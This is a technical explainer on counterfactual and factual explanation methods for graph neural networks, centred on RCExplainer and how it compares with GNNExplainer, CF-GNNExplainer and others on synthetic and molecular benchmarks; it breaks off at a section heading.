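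$$\frac{n(\mathcal{P}) - n(\mathcal{P} \cup \{h\}) + \epsilon}{m(\mathcal{P}) - m(\mathcal{P} \cup \{h\})}$$

The numerator is the number of graphs of the class that the new boundary would cut off, and the denominator is the number of unwanted graphs it would remove. Suppose the current piece contains 100 graphs of class A and 60 of other classes. One boundary would cut off 5 A graphs and 50 others, a ratio of about 0.10. Another would cut off 1 A graph and 5 others, a ratio of about 0.20. RCExplainer picks the first because it loses fewer A graphs for each unwanted graph it removes. When several boundaries cut off no A graphs, the small constant $\epsilon$ makes the ratio lowest for the one that removes the most unwanted graphs.

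One region may not hold every graph of a class. RCExplainer therefore sets aside the graphs it has covered and repeats the search on the rest, which Bajaj and colleagues call peeling off:

```
for each class c:
    rest = training graphs that the model assigns to c
    while rest is not empty:
        P = no boundaries
        while the region contains more than d graphs of other classes:
            add to P the boundary with the lowest ratio
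        save the region as a decision region of c
        remove the graphs it covers from rest
```

The tolerance `d` is the number of graphs from other classes that would remain in the region even if it used every sampled boundary. Without this tolerance, the inner loop might never end, because the sample can lack a boundary that excludes some of those graphs.

The classes in this procedure are the ones the model predicts. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) lists labelled examples among RCExplainer's requirements, but unlabelled graphs would also work, as long as they resemble the ones the model normally receives.

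### Scoring edges with a shared network

GNNExplainer adjusts a separate number for each edge of each graph. RCExplainer trains a single network, $f_\theta$, with two fully connected layers and a hidden layer of 64 units, and uses it for every edge of every graph. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the network receives the embeddings $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$ that the GNN's last convolution layer computes for the two nodes. It outputs the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation:

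$$M_{ij} = f_\theta(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$$

After training, the explanation consists of all edges with a value above 0.5. The user does not have to choose its size in advance, whereas GNNExplainer requires the user to set a size, $K_M$.

A hard cut at 0.5 would give no gradient for training, so during training RCExplainer uses two weighted copies of the graph. The first, $G_\theta$, represents the explanation and gives each edge the weight $M_{ij}$. The second, $G'_\theta$, represents the graph left after deleting the explanation and gives each edge the weight $1 - M_{ij}$. RCExplainer runs the GNN on both, whereas GNNExplainer runs it only on the explanation.

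RCExplainer uses the decision regions only to train its explanation network. To explain a new graph, it runs the GNN once, and the trained network then gives each edge a score.

### The four loss terms

The network's parameters $\theta$ minimise a sum over all training graphs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{G} \Big\{(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{opp} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{same} + \mu\,\mathcal{R}_{discrete} + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{sparse}\Big\}$$

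The last two terms are similar to GNNExplainer's penalties. $\mathcal{R}_{sparse}$ is the sum of all edge weights, and $\mathcal{R}_{discrete}$ is their average entropy. This entropy has to be low for the weighted copies to resemble the real explanation and remainder.

The first two terms use the decision region that contains $G$. Let $\mathcal{H}_G$ be the set of its boundaries, and let $\mathcal{B}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_i$ for boundary $i$. The sign of $\mathcal{B}_i$ shows on which side of the boundary a point lies, and its size grows with the distance. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, the terms are

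$$\mathcal{L}_{same} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}_G|}\sum_{i} \sigma\big(-\mathcal{B}_i(\phi_{gc}(G))\,\mathcal{B}_i(\phi_{gc}(G_\theta))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{opp} = \min_{i}\, \sigma\big(\mathcal{B}_i(\phi_{gc}(G))\,\mathcal{B}_i(\phi_{gc}(G'_\theta))\big)$$

The product is positive when two points lie on the same side of a boundary and negative when they lie on opposite sides. $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ is low when the explanation lies on the same side as the original graph, and $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is low when the remainder lies on the opposite side. $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ averages over all boundaries because a point must be on the right side of every boundary to be inside the region. $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ takes the minimum because crossing one boundary is enough to leave the region.

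In the example with the boundaries $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, suppose the original graph has the embedding (3, 2), the explanation (2.5, 1.5) and the remainder (0.5, 1.8). The values work out as follows:

| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{B}$ for the original graph | 2 | 1 |
| $\mathcal{B}$ for the explanation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $\mathcal{B}$ for the remainder | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| "same side" value | σ(−3) = 0.047 | σ(−0.5) = 0.378 |
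| "opposite side" value | σ(−1) = 0.269 | σ(0.8) = 0.690 |

$\mathcal{L}_{same}$ is the average of 0.047 and 0.378, about 0.21. $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is the smaller of 0.269 and 0.690, about 0.27. A value of $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ below 0.5 means the remainder has crossed at least one boundary. Here it has crossed $x_1 = 1$, and the model now predicts B.

The same loss terms can be applied to paper P, where links *a* and *b* contribute +3 each to class A and links *c* and *d* contribute −1 each. The sum can serve as a one-number embedding with a boundary at 0. The full graph is at 4. If the explanation is *a* alone, the remainder is at 1, still on the side of class A, and $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is σ(4) = 0.98. If the explanation is *a* and *b*, the remainder is at −2 and $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is σ(−8) = 0.0003. $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ is almost zero in both cases. The total loss is therefore much lower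 for the pair, and it no longer has a low point at *a* alone or *b* alone where the search could get stuck.

When a graph is close to a boundary, however, $\mathcal{B}_i(\phi_{gc}(G))$ is small, so the product is small wherever the remainder ends up. If the original graph is at 0.1 and the remainder at −2, the loss is σ(−0.2) = 0.45, only slightly lower than the 0.5 for a remainder exactly on the boundary. Training therefore gives most weight to predictions far from the boundary and little to those that a small deletion could most easily change.

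Leaving a decision region also does not always change the predicted class. The peeling off can give a class several regions, so the remainder may move from one region of class A into another. $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ would then be low even though the prediction stays the same.

### Asking about one particular class

To explain why a graph belongs to one class and not to another specific one, Bajaj and colleagues replace the set of boundaries in both terms with the single boundary between the two classes.

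The researchers tested RCExplainer on an artificial dataset with three classes. Each graph contained two planted patterns, called motifs, and each pair of classes shared one motif. For a graph of the first class, training against the boundary with the second class highlighted the motif that the second class lacks. Training against the boundary with the third class highlighted the other motif. They saw the same behaviour for the other two classes, but the study illustrates only a few cases, on graphs built for the purpose. GNNExplainer can also target a class other than the predicted one, but it then looks for edges that support that class rather than edges that separate it from the predicted class.

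### From graphs to nodes

RCExplainer was designed for classifiers of whole graphs, and an appendix describes a version for node classifiers. In this version, the decision regions lie in the space of node embeddings after the last convolution layer, and the greedy search counts nodes instead of graphs. To explain a node, RCExplainer scores only the edges in that node's computation graph, since no other edges can affect the prediction. The network, the loss terms and the 0.5 threshold stay the same.

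In this adaptation, the network receives the embeddings of an edge's two end nodes, and the appendix mentions no other input to indicate which node is being explained. If the embeddings come from the full graph, an edge gets the same score in every explanation that includes it. Ying and colleagues had rejected attention weights for the same reason. Giving the network the explained node's embedding as a third input would solve this problem.

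The regions may also contribute less on citation graphs. Many GCNs for these graphs end in a convolution layer that outputs the class scores directly. A paper's embedding is then its list of scores, and the boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. CiteSeer's six classes have 15 such boundaries, five for each class. A paper leaves its class's region when another class scores higher, which changes the prediction, so the problem of several regions per class disappears. But the regions then contain no information beyond the ranking of the classes, so any resistance to noise has to come from training one network on many nodes.

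### How much weight the counterfactual term gets

The parameter $\lambda$ divides the weight between keeping the prediction and changing it. Bajaj and colleagues used very different values for their two tasks:

| | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, weight of "same side" | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| $1 - \lambda$, weight of "opposite side" | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| $\beta$, size penalty | 0.006 | 0.00006 or 0.0006 |
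| $\mu$, entropy penalty | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The counterfactual term has nine times the weight of the factual one for graphs, but for nodes the factual term has almost six times the weight. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

It can reverse the choice between two explanations. In the earlier model with three classes, where the original graph is at (3, 2), suppose two candidate explanations have the same size. The first is the one from the worked example. The second keeps the embedding exactly at (3, 2), but deleting it moves the graph only to (1.2, 1.2), where the model still predicts A.

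| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Class after deletion | B | A |
| $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ | 0.212 | 0.143 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ | 0.269 | 0.550 |
| Weighted sum at $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.263 | 0.509 |
| Weighted sum at $\lambda = 0.85$ | 0.221 | 0.204 |

With the setting for graphs, the first explanation has a much lower loss. With the setting for nodes, the second has the lower loss, even though deleting it does not change the class. The ranking switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.80.

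They tested the effect of $\lambda$ on BA-2motifs, a dataset of artificial graphs, by varying it from 0.01 to 0.90 and measuring how far confidence fell after deletion. The best value was 0.1. The worst was 0.9, and they attribute its poor result to the low weight of $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$. The value they use for nodes is close to the worst value in this test, although the best value may differ between tasks.

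They likely set $\lambda$ to 0.85 because they scored node explanations by comparing them with planted motifs. Finding a whole motif is closer to the factual task, since removing one or two edges may be enough to break a motif, but an explanation that is sufficient by itself usually needs all of it. RCExplainer found the motifs very accurately, but they never compared it with other explainers on how well its deletions change a *node's* class. "Counterfactual" therefore describes the version for graphs well, but the version for nodes is mainly a factual explainer with a counterfactual correction. Kosan and colleagues later tested RCExplainer as a factual method by setting $\lambda$ to 1, which removes the counterfactual term.

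### Deleting the explanation from whole graphs

The main experiments use three graph classification datasets: BA-2motifs, the Mutagenicity molecules from GNNExplainer's case study, and NCI1, which has 4,110 chemical compounds. The model being explained is a GCN with three convolution layers, and its test accuracy is 0.91 on BA-2motifs, 0.91 on Mutagenicity and 0.84 on NCI1.

Bajaj and colleagues first compared the methods' deletion drops at equal sparsity, from roughly 75 to 95 percent. RCExplainer had the largest drop on all three datasets at every sparsity level. CF-GNNExplainer, which also searches for deletions but fits each explanation separately, did best among the existing methods. GNNExplainer had smaller drops than both, as did PGExplainer, an earlier method that trains one shared network like RCExplainer but uses an objective like GNNExplainer's. SubgraphX, which searches through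 subgraphs, also did worse, though its score depends heavily on what counts as deletion.

This ranking is expected, since the two leading methods optimise something close to the score. It still confirms that the training works, and that a network trained once can beat a search that starts over for every graph.

Following earlier work, the team computed the drop in confidence only for graphs with a positive label, which for Mutagenicity means the mutagenic compounds. This restriction probably helps all the methods, because a molecule that is mutagenic because of an NO₂ group has a group to delete, while deleting bonds from a molecule that is harmless because it lacks such a group may never make the model predict "mutagenic". The results therefore don't show how well RCExplainer explains the other class. They are also averages, so they don't give the share of graphs whose class changed, which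 Kosan and colleagues later found to be low on several datasets.

In one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer found both NO₂ groups and gave the highest weights to the bonds that attach them to the carbon rings. The counterfactual term favors these bonds because cutting them separates the groups from the rings.

### Adding noise

For the second experiment, the team changed up to about 30 percent of a graph's nodes and edges by adding noise to features and randomly inserting or deleting edges. They used only noisy graphs whose prediction stayed the same. They treated the eight highest-ranked edges of the original explanation as the correct answer and scored the new explanation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that one of these eight edges ranks above a randomly chosen other edge in the new explanation. A value of 1 means that all eight edges still rank above the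 rest, and random ranking would give 0.5.

RCExplainer had the highest AUC on all three datasets, and GNNExplainer had the lowest on most of them. Even without noise, GNNExplainer's AUC was well below 1, because two runs on the same graph gave different explanations. Part of its apparent sensitivity to noise therefore comes from its random starting mask. The results were similar with 4 or 12 edges as the correct answer.

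PGExplainer was about as robust as RCExplainer on Mutagenicity but far less robust on BA-2motifs and NCI1. Bajaj and colleagues' explanation is that many molecules in Mutagenicity share parts such as carbon rings, which a shared network can easily learn to recognise, while the graphs in the other two datasets have less in common.

A high AUC shows that an explanation is consistent, not that it is correct. An explainer that ranked edges by how many links their end nodes have, without using the model, might also score well. The robustness result matters mainly because RCExplainer also led the deletion test.

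Random noise is also a mild test, because an explanation can remain valid under thousands of random changes and still fail under one chosen deliberately. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires an explanation to remain both factual and counterfactual under *any* change to at most $k$ pairs of nodes, where a change adds a missing edge or removes an existing one.

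### Do the decision regions matter?

To find out whether the regions were responsible for these results, Bajaj and colleagues built a version without them, RCExp-NoLDB ("LDB" stands for linear decision boundary). It uses the same shared network but works directly with the probability $p$ of the predicted class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{conf} = -\log p(G_\theta) - \frac{\eta}{\log p(G'_\theta)}$$

The first part rewards explanations that keep the prediction, and the second rewards those whose removal from the graph changes it, with $\eta$ setting the balance between the two. The full RCExplainer did significantly better in the deletion test and was more robust. The team concluded that the boundaries make explanations more faithful and more stable.

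The comparison supports this only in part, because the two versions differ in more than the boundaries. The second part of $\mathcal{L}_{conf}$ falls by 90$\eta$ when the probability for the remainder drops from 0.99 to 0.90, but by only about 1$\eta$ when it drops from 0.50 to 0.10. In a two-class model, the second drop means that the class has changed and the model is now confident of the other one. Training therefore rewards slightly reducing very high confidence far more than changing a prediction. A version without boundaries but with a more even penalty might have come closer to the full method, but the paper does not test one.

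### Time per explanation

On Mutagenicity, the team also measured the average time to explain one new graph:

| Method | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 0.01 |
| PGExplainer | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.2 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 4.6 |
| PGM-Explainer | 13.1 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 |

PGM-Explainer disturbs nodes at random and fits a statistical model to the effects. The two methods with a shared network are the fastest, but their times exclude training. RCExplainer trains for 600 passes over the data, and the paper does not report how long this takes. Explaining all 4,337 molecules would take GNNExplainer about 87 minutes and RCExplainer about 43 seconds, so RCExplainer saves time overall if its preparation takes less than about 86 minutes. GNNExplainer may well be faster for a user with only a few predictions to explain.

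### What RCExplainer requires and leaves out

Like GNNExplainer, RCExplainer needs a model through which it can compute gradients. It also needs the embeddings from the last convolution layer and a collection of graphs or nodes from which to build the regions. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its predictions therefore can't use RCExplainer, and *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* does not include it among the six black-box methods it lists. The need for training data can also be an obstacle when the data are private, and Bajaj and colleagues warn that an explanation could itself expose private information.

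The RCExplainer paper restricts the method to GNNs with piecewise linear activation functions and leaves other kinds to future work. The argument about flat boundaries strictly requires this property only in the layers after the last convolution. Kosan and colleagues later applied RCExplainer to graph attention networks and two other architectures.

RCExplainer can only delete edges, so it cannot find a counterfactual explanation for some predictions. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a model that detects cycles. If the input is a tree, which has no cycles, the only way to change the prediction is to add an edge. The survey also notes that RCExplainer does not guarantee the smallest deletion. The edges it selects must also be enough to keep the prediction on their own, which can require more edges than would need to be deleted to change it.

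Some newer explainers do not have this restriction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents XPlore, which allows other edits, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares explainers that only delete edges with ones based on generative models. RCExplainer is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

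For citation graphs, RCExplainer's most serious omission may be node features. It has no feature mask, so it can't show that a paper's own words determined its class. Suppose P's words contributed +3 to class A instead of nothing. Deleting *a* and *b* would then leave 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the model would still predict A. No set of deleted links could change the class, and any links RCExplainer returned would leave out the main reason for the prediction.

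## Tests on artificial graphs with planted answers (2019 to 2022)

Nobody knows the right explanations for a citation graph, so Ying and colleagues built four artificial graphs for which they could decide the right explanations in advance. They attached dozens of copies of a small pattern (a motif) to a large base graph and trained a GNN to recognise the nodes in those motifs. Bajaj and colleagues later tested the node version of RCExplainer on the same four graphs.

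### The four graphs

BA-Shapes starts from a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph of 300 nodes. Such a graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few large hubs. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to random nodes and added some random edges as noise. A house is a square with a triangle on top, with five nodes and six edges. The model classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not in a house. The nodes have no informative features, so the model can only use the links to tell the classes apart.

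BA-Community combines two BA-Shapes graphs. Its nodes have features, and each belongs to one of eight classes depending on its role and which of the two communities it is in. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid use a binary tree as the base, and the model only has to decide whether a node belongs to a motif.

| Graph | Base | Motif | Edges per motif | Classes | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph | house | 6 | 4 | 700 |
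| BA-Community | two BA graphs | house | 6 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | six-node cycle | 6 | 2 | 871 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 3×3 grid | 12 | 2 | 1,231 or 1,020 |

The graphs used in experiments don't always match the 2019 description. Ying and colleagues specify 80 cycles for Tree-Cycles, but a total of 871 nodes matches a 511-node tree with 60 cycles. For Tree-Grid, Lucic and colleagues list 1,231 nodes, which matches the same tree with 80 grids, while Bajaj and colleagues list 1,020, which doesn't match any whole number of grids. Two papers that report a score on "Tree-Grid" may therefore have used different graphs.

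Researchers treat the motif as the right explanation because a node is the top of a house only if the links around it form a house. A model that has learned this rule must therefore be using those links. Nodes in the base graph have no planted answer, and researchers usually leave them out of the score.

Even for a model that has learned the rule, the motif is only an approximate answer. The GNNs in these tests have three layers, but opposite corners of a 3×3 grid are four links apart, so two of the twelve edges in the planted answer can't carry any message to a corner node unless a random edge provides a shortcut. In Tree-Cycles, before random edges are added, one node in each cycle is three links from the point where the cycle joins the tree. That node's computation graph contains only the cycle, so every explainer gets the right answer for it.

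### Scoring edges against the motif

Ying and colleagues treat explanation as binary classification, in which motif edges are positive, all other edges are negative, and the explainer's edge weights are the scores. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random non-motif edge. Some papers also report accuracy, typically for only the highest-ranked edges, such as the share of the top six that belong to the house motif.

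The same AUC can mean very different things on different graphs. According to Lucic and colleagues, the average computation graph in BA-Shapes has 1,106 edges. Suppose six of these form the house, and an explainer ranks 50 irrelevant edges above all six. The AUC is 1 − 50/1,100 = 0.955, although a user who looks at the top six edges sees no part of the house. The average computation graph in Tree-Cycles has 19 edges, 13 of them outside the cycle. If an explainer ranks one irrelevant edge above the whole cycle, the AUC is 1 − 1/13 = 0.923, which is lower even though the explanation is much better.

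### The scores of GNNExplainer and RCExplainer

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with gradients and with attention weights. GNNExplainer's accuracy was 17.1 percent higher on average, and up to 43.0 percent higher on Tree-Grid, where the baselines missed the grids. They had to train a separate model for the attention baseline, so in that comparison both the model and the explainer differ. They did not include a baseline that ignores the model, such as choosing the edges nearest to the explained node.

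A year later, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, the method with one shared network, and tested it on the same kind of motifs. Bajaj and colleagues then published the following comparison. Each cell gives the AUC and then the accuracy:

| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGM-Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer | RCExplainer |
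|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 / 0.729 | 0.963 / 0.932 | – / 0.965 | – / 0.960 | 0.998 / 0.973 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 / 0.750 | 0.945 / 0.872 | – / 0.926 | – / – | 0.995 / 0.916 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 / 0.862 | 0.987 / 0.924 | – / 0.954 | – / 0.940 | 0.993 / 0.993 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 / 0.741 | 0.907 / 0.871 | – / 0.885 | – / 0.960 | 0.995 / 0.974 |

RCExplainer has the best AUC on all four graphs, with values close to the maximum of 1. It also has the best accuracy on three of them and is slightly behind PGM-Explainer on the fourth, BA-Community.

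The AUC values for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer probably come from older papers, not from the same experiment as RCExplainer's. Bajaj and colleagues write that they ran the baselines from public code with default settings and chose RCExplainer's settings themselves, but they give error margins only for RCExplainer. On BA-Community, PGExplainer's 0.945 is also 13.0 percent higher than GNNExplainer's 0.836, which is exactly the largest node classification gain that Luo and colleagues had reported. If the values are older, they describe explanations of different trained models.

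Bajaj and colleagues copied the scores for CF-GNNExplainer from the paper by Lucic and colleagues because the method's code was not yet available. Lucic and colleagues used different models, a different definition of accuracy and, for Tree-Grid, a graph of a different size.

### CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method for nodes

Lucic and colleagues designed CF-GNNExplainer to find the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's class. Like GNNExplainer, it optimises one number per edge and starts afresh for every prediction. It minimises

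$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbf{1}[f(v) = f(\bar v)]\;\mathcal{L}_{NLL}\big(f(v), g(\bar v)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist}(v, \bar v)$$

where $v$ is the node with its original computation graph, $\bar v$ is the same node after the deletions, $f$ is the model, and $g$ is the model rewritten so that the edge numbers are its adjustable part. $\mathcal{L}_{NLL}$ is the negative log-probability of the original class. The minus sign makes the search push that probability down, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ switches this term off once the class has changed. $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ counts the deleted edges.

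The search begins with every edge present. At each step, the method passes each edge's number through a sigmoid, deletes the edges whose result is below 0.5, and runs the original model on what is left. If the class changes, it saves the deletion, unless it has already found a smaller one. After 500 steps, it returns the smallest saved deletion. The user doesn't choose the size of the deletion. The starting point is fixed, so repeated runs should give the same result. For paper P, links *a* and *b* have the same effect, so their numbers fall together and the method deletes both.

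For the comparison, the team deleted the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest. Each cell below gives the share of nodes whose class changed, followed by the accuracy. The random search tries 500 random deletions and keeps the smallest one that changes the class.

| What the method deletes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer's edges | 0.79 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
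| GNNExplainer's top edge | 0.35 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.79 | 0.10 / 0.52 |
| GNNExplainer's top edges, as many as in the motif | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.24 |
| Best of the random deletions | 1.00 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| All links of the explained node | 0.54 / – | 0.39 / – | 0.79 / 0.99 |

CF-GNNExplainer changes far more predictions than GNNExplainer and deletes only 1.5 to 2.4 edges on average, but it finds no counterfactual explanation for 39 percent of the nodes in BA-Shapes. Deleting all of a node's own edges works more often there but removes about 10.6 edges. The random search always succeeds, but on BA-Shapes it deletes about 503 edges.

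Lucic and colleagues note that GNNExplainer's poor result is unsurprising because its designers did not build it to find counterfactual explanations. This is a fair defence of its deletion scores.

The defence doesn't cover accuracy, since Ying and colleagues had themselves tested GNNExplainer on finding motif edges. Bajaj and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.729 for it on BA-Shapes. In the experiment by Lucic and colleagues on the same dataset, it reached 0.24 when it was allowed six edges, not far above the 0.17 of the random search. The models, the settings and the definitions of accuracy may all have contributed to this gap, but it is too large for either figure to be treated as GNNExplainer's general accuracy on BA-Shapes.

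Lucic and colleagues describe an explanation as correct only if every deleted edge lies inside a motif. A search that deletes hundreds of edges would almost never meet this standard, so the reported 0.17 is probably the average share of deleted edges that lie in motifs. The explained node's own house has only six edges, so the share could hardly reach 17 percent unless edges in other houses also count as correct.

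RCExplainer's network appears to give an edge the same score whichever node it is explaining. If a test counts the edges of every house as correct, such a network can get a perfect score just by learning to recognise houses. Bajaj and colleagues count edges as positive when they are "part of a motif", which leaves open whether houses other than the explained node's own also count. PGExplainer's network avoids this problem because it also receives the embedding of the explained node. RCExplainer's AUC of 0.998 shows that it finds houses, but it may not show that it can explain one node rather than its neighbour.

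### When the model does not use the motif

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption behind all these scores, that the model bases its predictions on the motif. A GNN can predict the right class without using the planted edges, and a faithful explainer then gets a low score for reporting what the model used. This can happen, for example, when the model predicts one class by default, without needing evidence for it, or when the graph contains more evidence than the model needs.

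Tree-Cycles illustrates this. Before the random edges are added, inner nodes of the tree have three links and leaves have one, while five of the six nodes in each cycle have two. A model that only counted each node's links would classify roughly 90 percent of the nodes correctly. A faithful explanation of its prediction for a cycle node would be that node's two links, a third of the planted answer. The model that Bajaj and colleagues explained reaches 99 percent, so it must use more than link counts, but not necessarily the whole cycle.

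The house has a similar problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside the house can be enough for the right prediction. A perfect factual explainer would then return only the triangle and miss three of the six planted edges counted as correct. A counterfactual explainer may need even fewer edges, which is why Lucic and colleagues did not require their method to find all six.

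In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN to classify graphs in four artificial datasets, and every model classified every graph correctly. In one dataset, BA-2motifs, graphs in one class contain a house and graphs in the other contain a five-node cycle. The house has one more edge than the cycle, so the average degree (edges per node) is 2.08 in graphs with a house and exactly 2 in graphs with a cycle. A model can therefore separate the classes perfectly by average degree, without using the shapes. The same shortcut works on two of the other three datasets.

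One of the three GNNs seems to have learned this shortcut. The researchers defined a second "correct" answer for it, consisting of the nodes with the most links, and scored the same explanations again. On BA-2motifs, the AUC of a gradient-based explainer rose from 0.776 to 1.0 for this network and fell from 1.0 to 0.412 for another. The explainer had therefore done well on both networks, and its lower score on one of them was due only to which answer was counted as correct.

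GNNExplainer did badly in this study, with an AUC against the planted motifs that was often close to 0.5, the value expected from random scores. On BA-2motifs, its AUC ranged from 0.367 to 0.843 depending on the network. Fontanesi and colleagues judged its explanations unreliable and did not score them against the second answer. Doing so might have raised some of the low values, but GNNExplainer also scored only 0.517 for one network on the dataset with coloured houses, where the average-degree shortcut does not exist.

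### Can better tests fix this?

One response is to check that the model is accurate before explaining it, which rules out models that never learned the task. On the node datasets, Ying and colleagues report accuracies of at least 95 percent, as do Bajaj and colleagues, while Lucic and colleagues report at least 87 percent. But the models in Fontanesi and colleagues' study were perfectly accurate, and one still used a different rule from the planted one.

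Tan and colleagues offer a more direct defence. They scored explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules in two ways, once against the known answer and once by whether keeping only the explanation preserves the model's prediction and deleting it changes the prediction. The two rankings were strongly correlated, which suggests that the models did use the motifs in those cases, at least roughly. Tan and colleagues also conclude that scores based on the model can replace planted answers on datasets that have none. That is harder to accept, because agreement on three datasets doesn't show that the two measures would agree on a citation graph, where the evidence for a class may be far more redundant.

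Other researchers tried to design graphs that give a model fewer ways to reach the right class. Faber and colleagues proposed three tasks, called infection, community and saturation. In the infection task, a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node. A GNN can learn that distance only from messages that travel along a path between the two, so the path is much more likely to be what the model used than a planted house is. Agarwal and colleagues followed with GraphXAI, a library that includes ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs of varying size and structure. Its designers tried to avoid redundant or trivial answers. Such graphs remove known shortcuts, but a trained model may still find one that the designers overlooked. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers,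 likewise notes that it is not always clear that the model used the planted answer.

*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of node classifiers, raised a different problem with the original graphs. Personalised PageRank gave the best results on them, although it doesn't use the model. It scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if the walk keeps returning to the explained node. This favours nearby edges, which works well because the motif is usually right next to the node. Gradient-based methods did better on graphs with more complex structure and meaningful features. A high score on BA-Shapes or Tree-Cycles therefore doesn't show that an explainer's output depends on the model it is supposed to explain.

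### Attempts to repeat the early results

Holdijk and colleagues reimplemented PGExplainer for a reproducibility challenge in 2021, and Bajaj and colleagues list this code as the source of their PGExplainer baseline. The replication used different GCN models from the original, so any difference in score could come from the models, even if the explainer is the same.

Another replication concerns SubgraphX, the method that searches through subgraphs. Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, rebuilt it and compared it with GNNExplainer on a smaller scale than the original study. They decided in advance that SubgraphX's computing time would be reasonable if it was at most ten times GNNExplainer's, and they measured about seven times. In the earlier timings by Bajaj and colleagues, SubgraphX took about 65 times as long. Running time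 can be measured without a planted answer, but it also depends heavily on the implementation and the graphs.

Researchers kept using the four graphs, and Kosan and colleagues included some of them in their 2023 benchmark. But RCExplainer's AUC on the original test was already between 0.993 and 0.998, so a newer explainer could score only slightly higher even if it were much better.

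## GNNX-Bench and the recommendation of both methods (2023 to 2024)

In October 2023, Kosan and colleagues posted GNNX-Bench, a more informative comparison that used real data. They revised it until March 2024 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It was the first benchmark to include counterfactual explainers for GNNs. For factual explanations, it recommends that practitioners use RCExplainer or GNNExplainer in most cases.

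### What the benchmark compared

The factual tests have results for seven explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer, GEM, RCExplainer and CF². TAGExplainer trains on a model's embeddings without knowing which task they will be used for. GEM first derives explanations from each edge's causal contribution, then trains a network to imitate them. RCExplainer and CF² can produce both factual and counterfactual explanations.

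Tan and colleagues introduced CF² in a 2022 paper. Like RCExplainer, it looks for an explanation that preserves the prediction and whose removal from the graph changes it. A parameter α sets the relative weight of these two aims. Like GNNExplainer, CF² is transductive. GNNX-Bench also includes CF² and RCExplainer in its counterfactual tests, along with CF-GNNExplainer and CLEAR. CLEAR uses a generative network to produce an edited graph and can add edges as well as delete them.

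The study uses thirteen datasets, none of them a citation graph. Ten are collections of graphs to classify, including molecules, proteins, film collaborations, Reddit threads and sentences. The other three, BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, are artificial graphs from 2019. The model being explained is usually a three-layer GCN. Its test accuracy on the graph collections ranges from 0.74 on DD, a set of proteins, to 0.999 on AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by whether they act against HIV.

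To compare factual explanations of equal size, Kosan and colleagues ranked each method's edges and kept the same number from the top. This overrides RCExplainer's rule of keeping every edge scored above 0.5. SubgraphX returns whole subgraphs instead of edge scores, so the researchers counted how often each edge appeared in its 20 best subgraphs. SubgraphX took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 Mutagenicity graphs, or 3.7 minutes per graph, so they ran it only on the test graphs, while the other methods explained the entire dataset. For methods with a trained network, this included the graphs they had trained on, but a separate run on test graphs alone gave similar results.

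GNNX-Bench tested two modified versions of RCExplainer under one name. It set λ to 1 for the factual tests, which removes the counterfactual term, and to 0 for the counterfactual tests, which removes the factual term. Its factual results are therefore little evidence of how well the original method performs, which is distinctive because it combines both aims.

### Keeping the prediction

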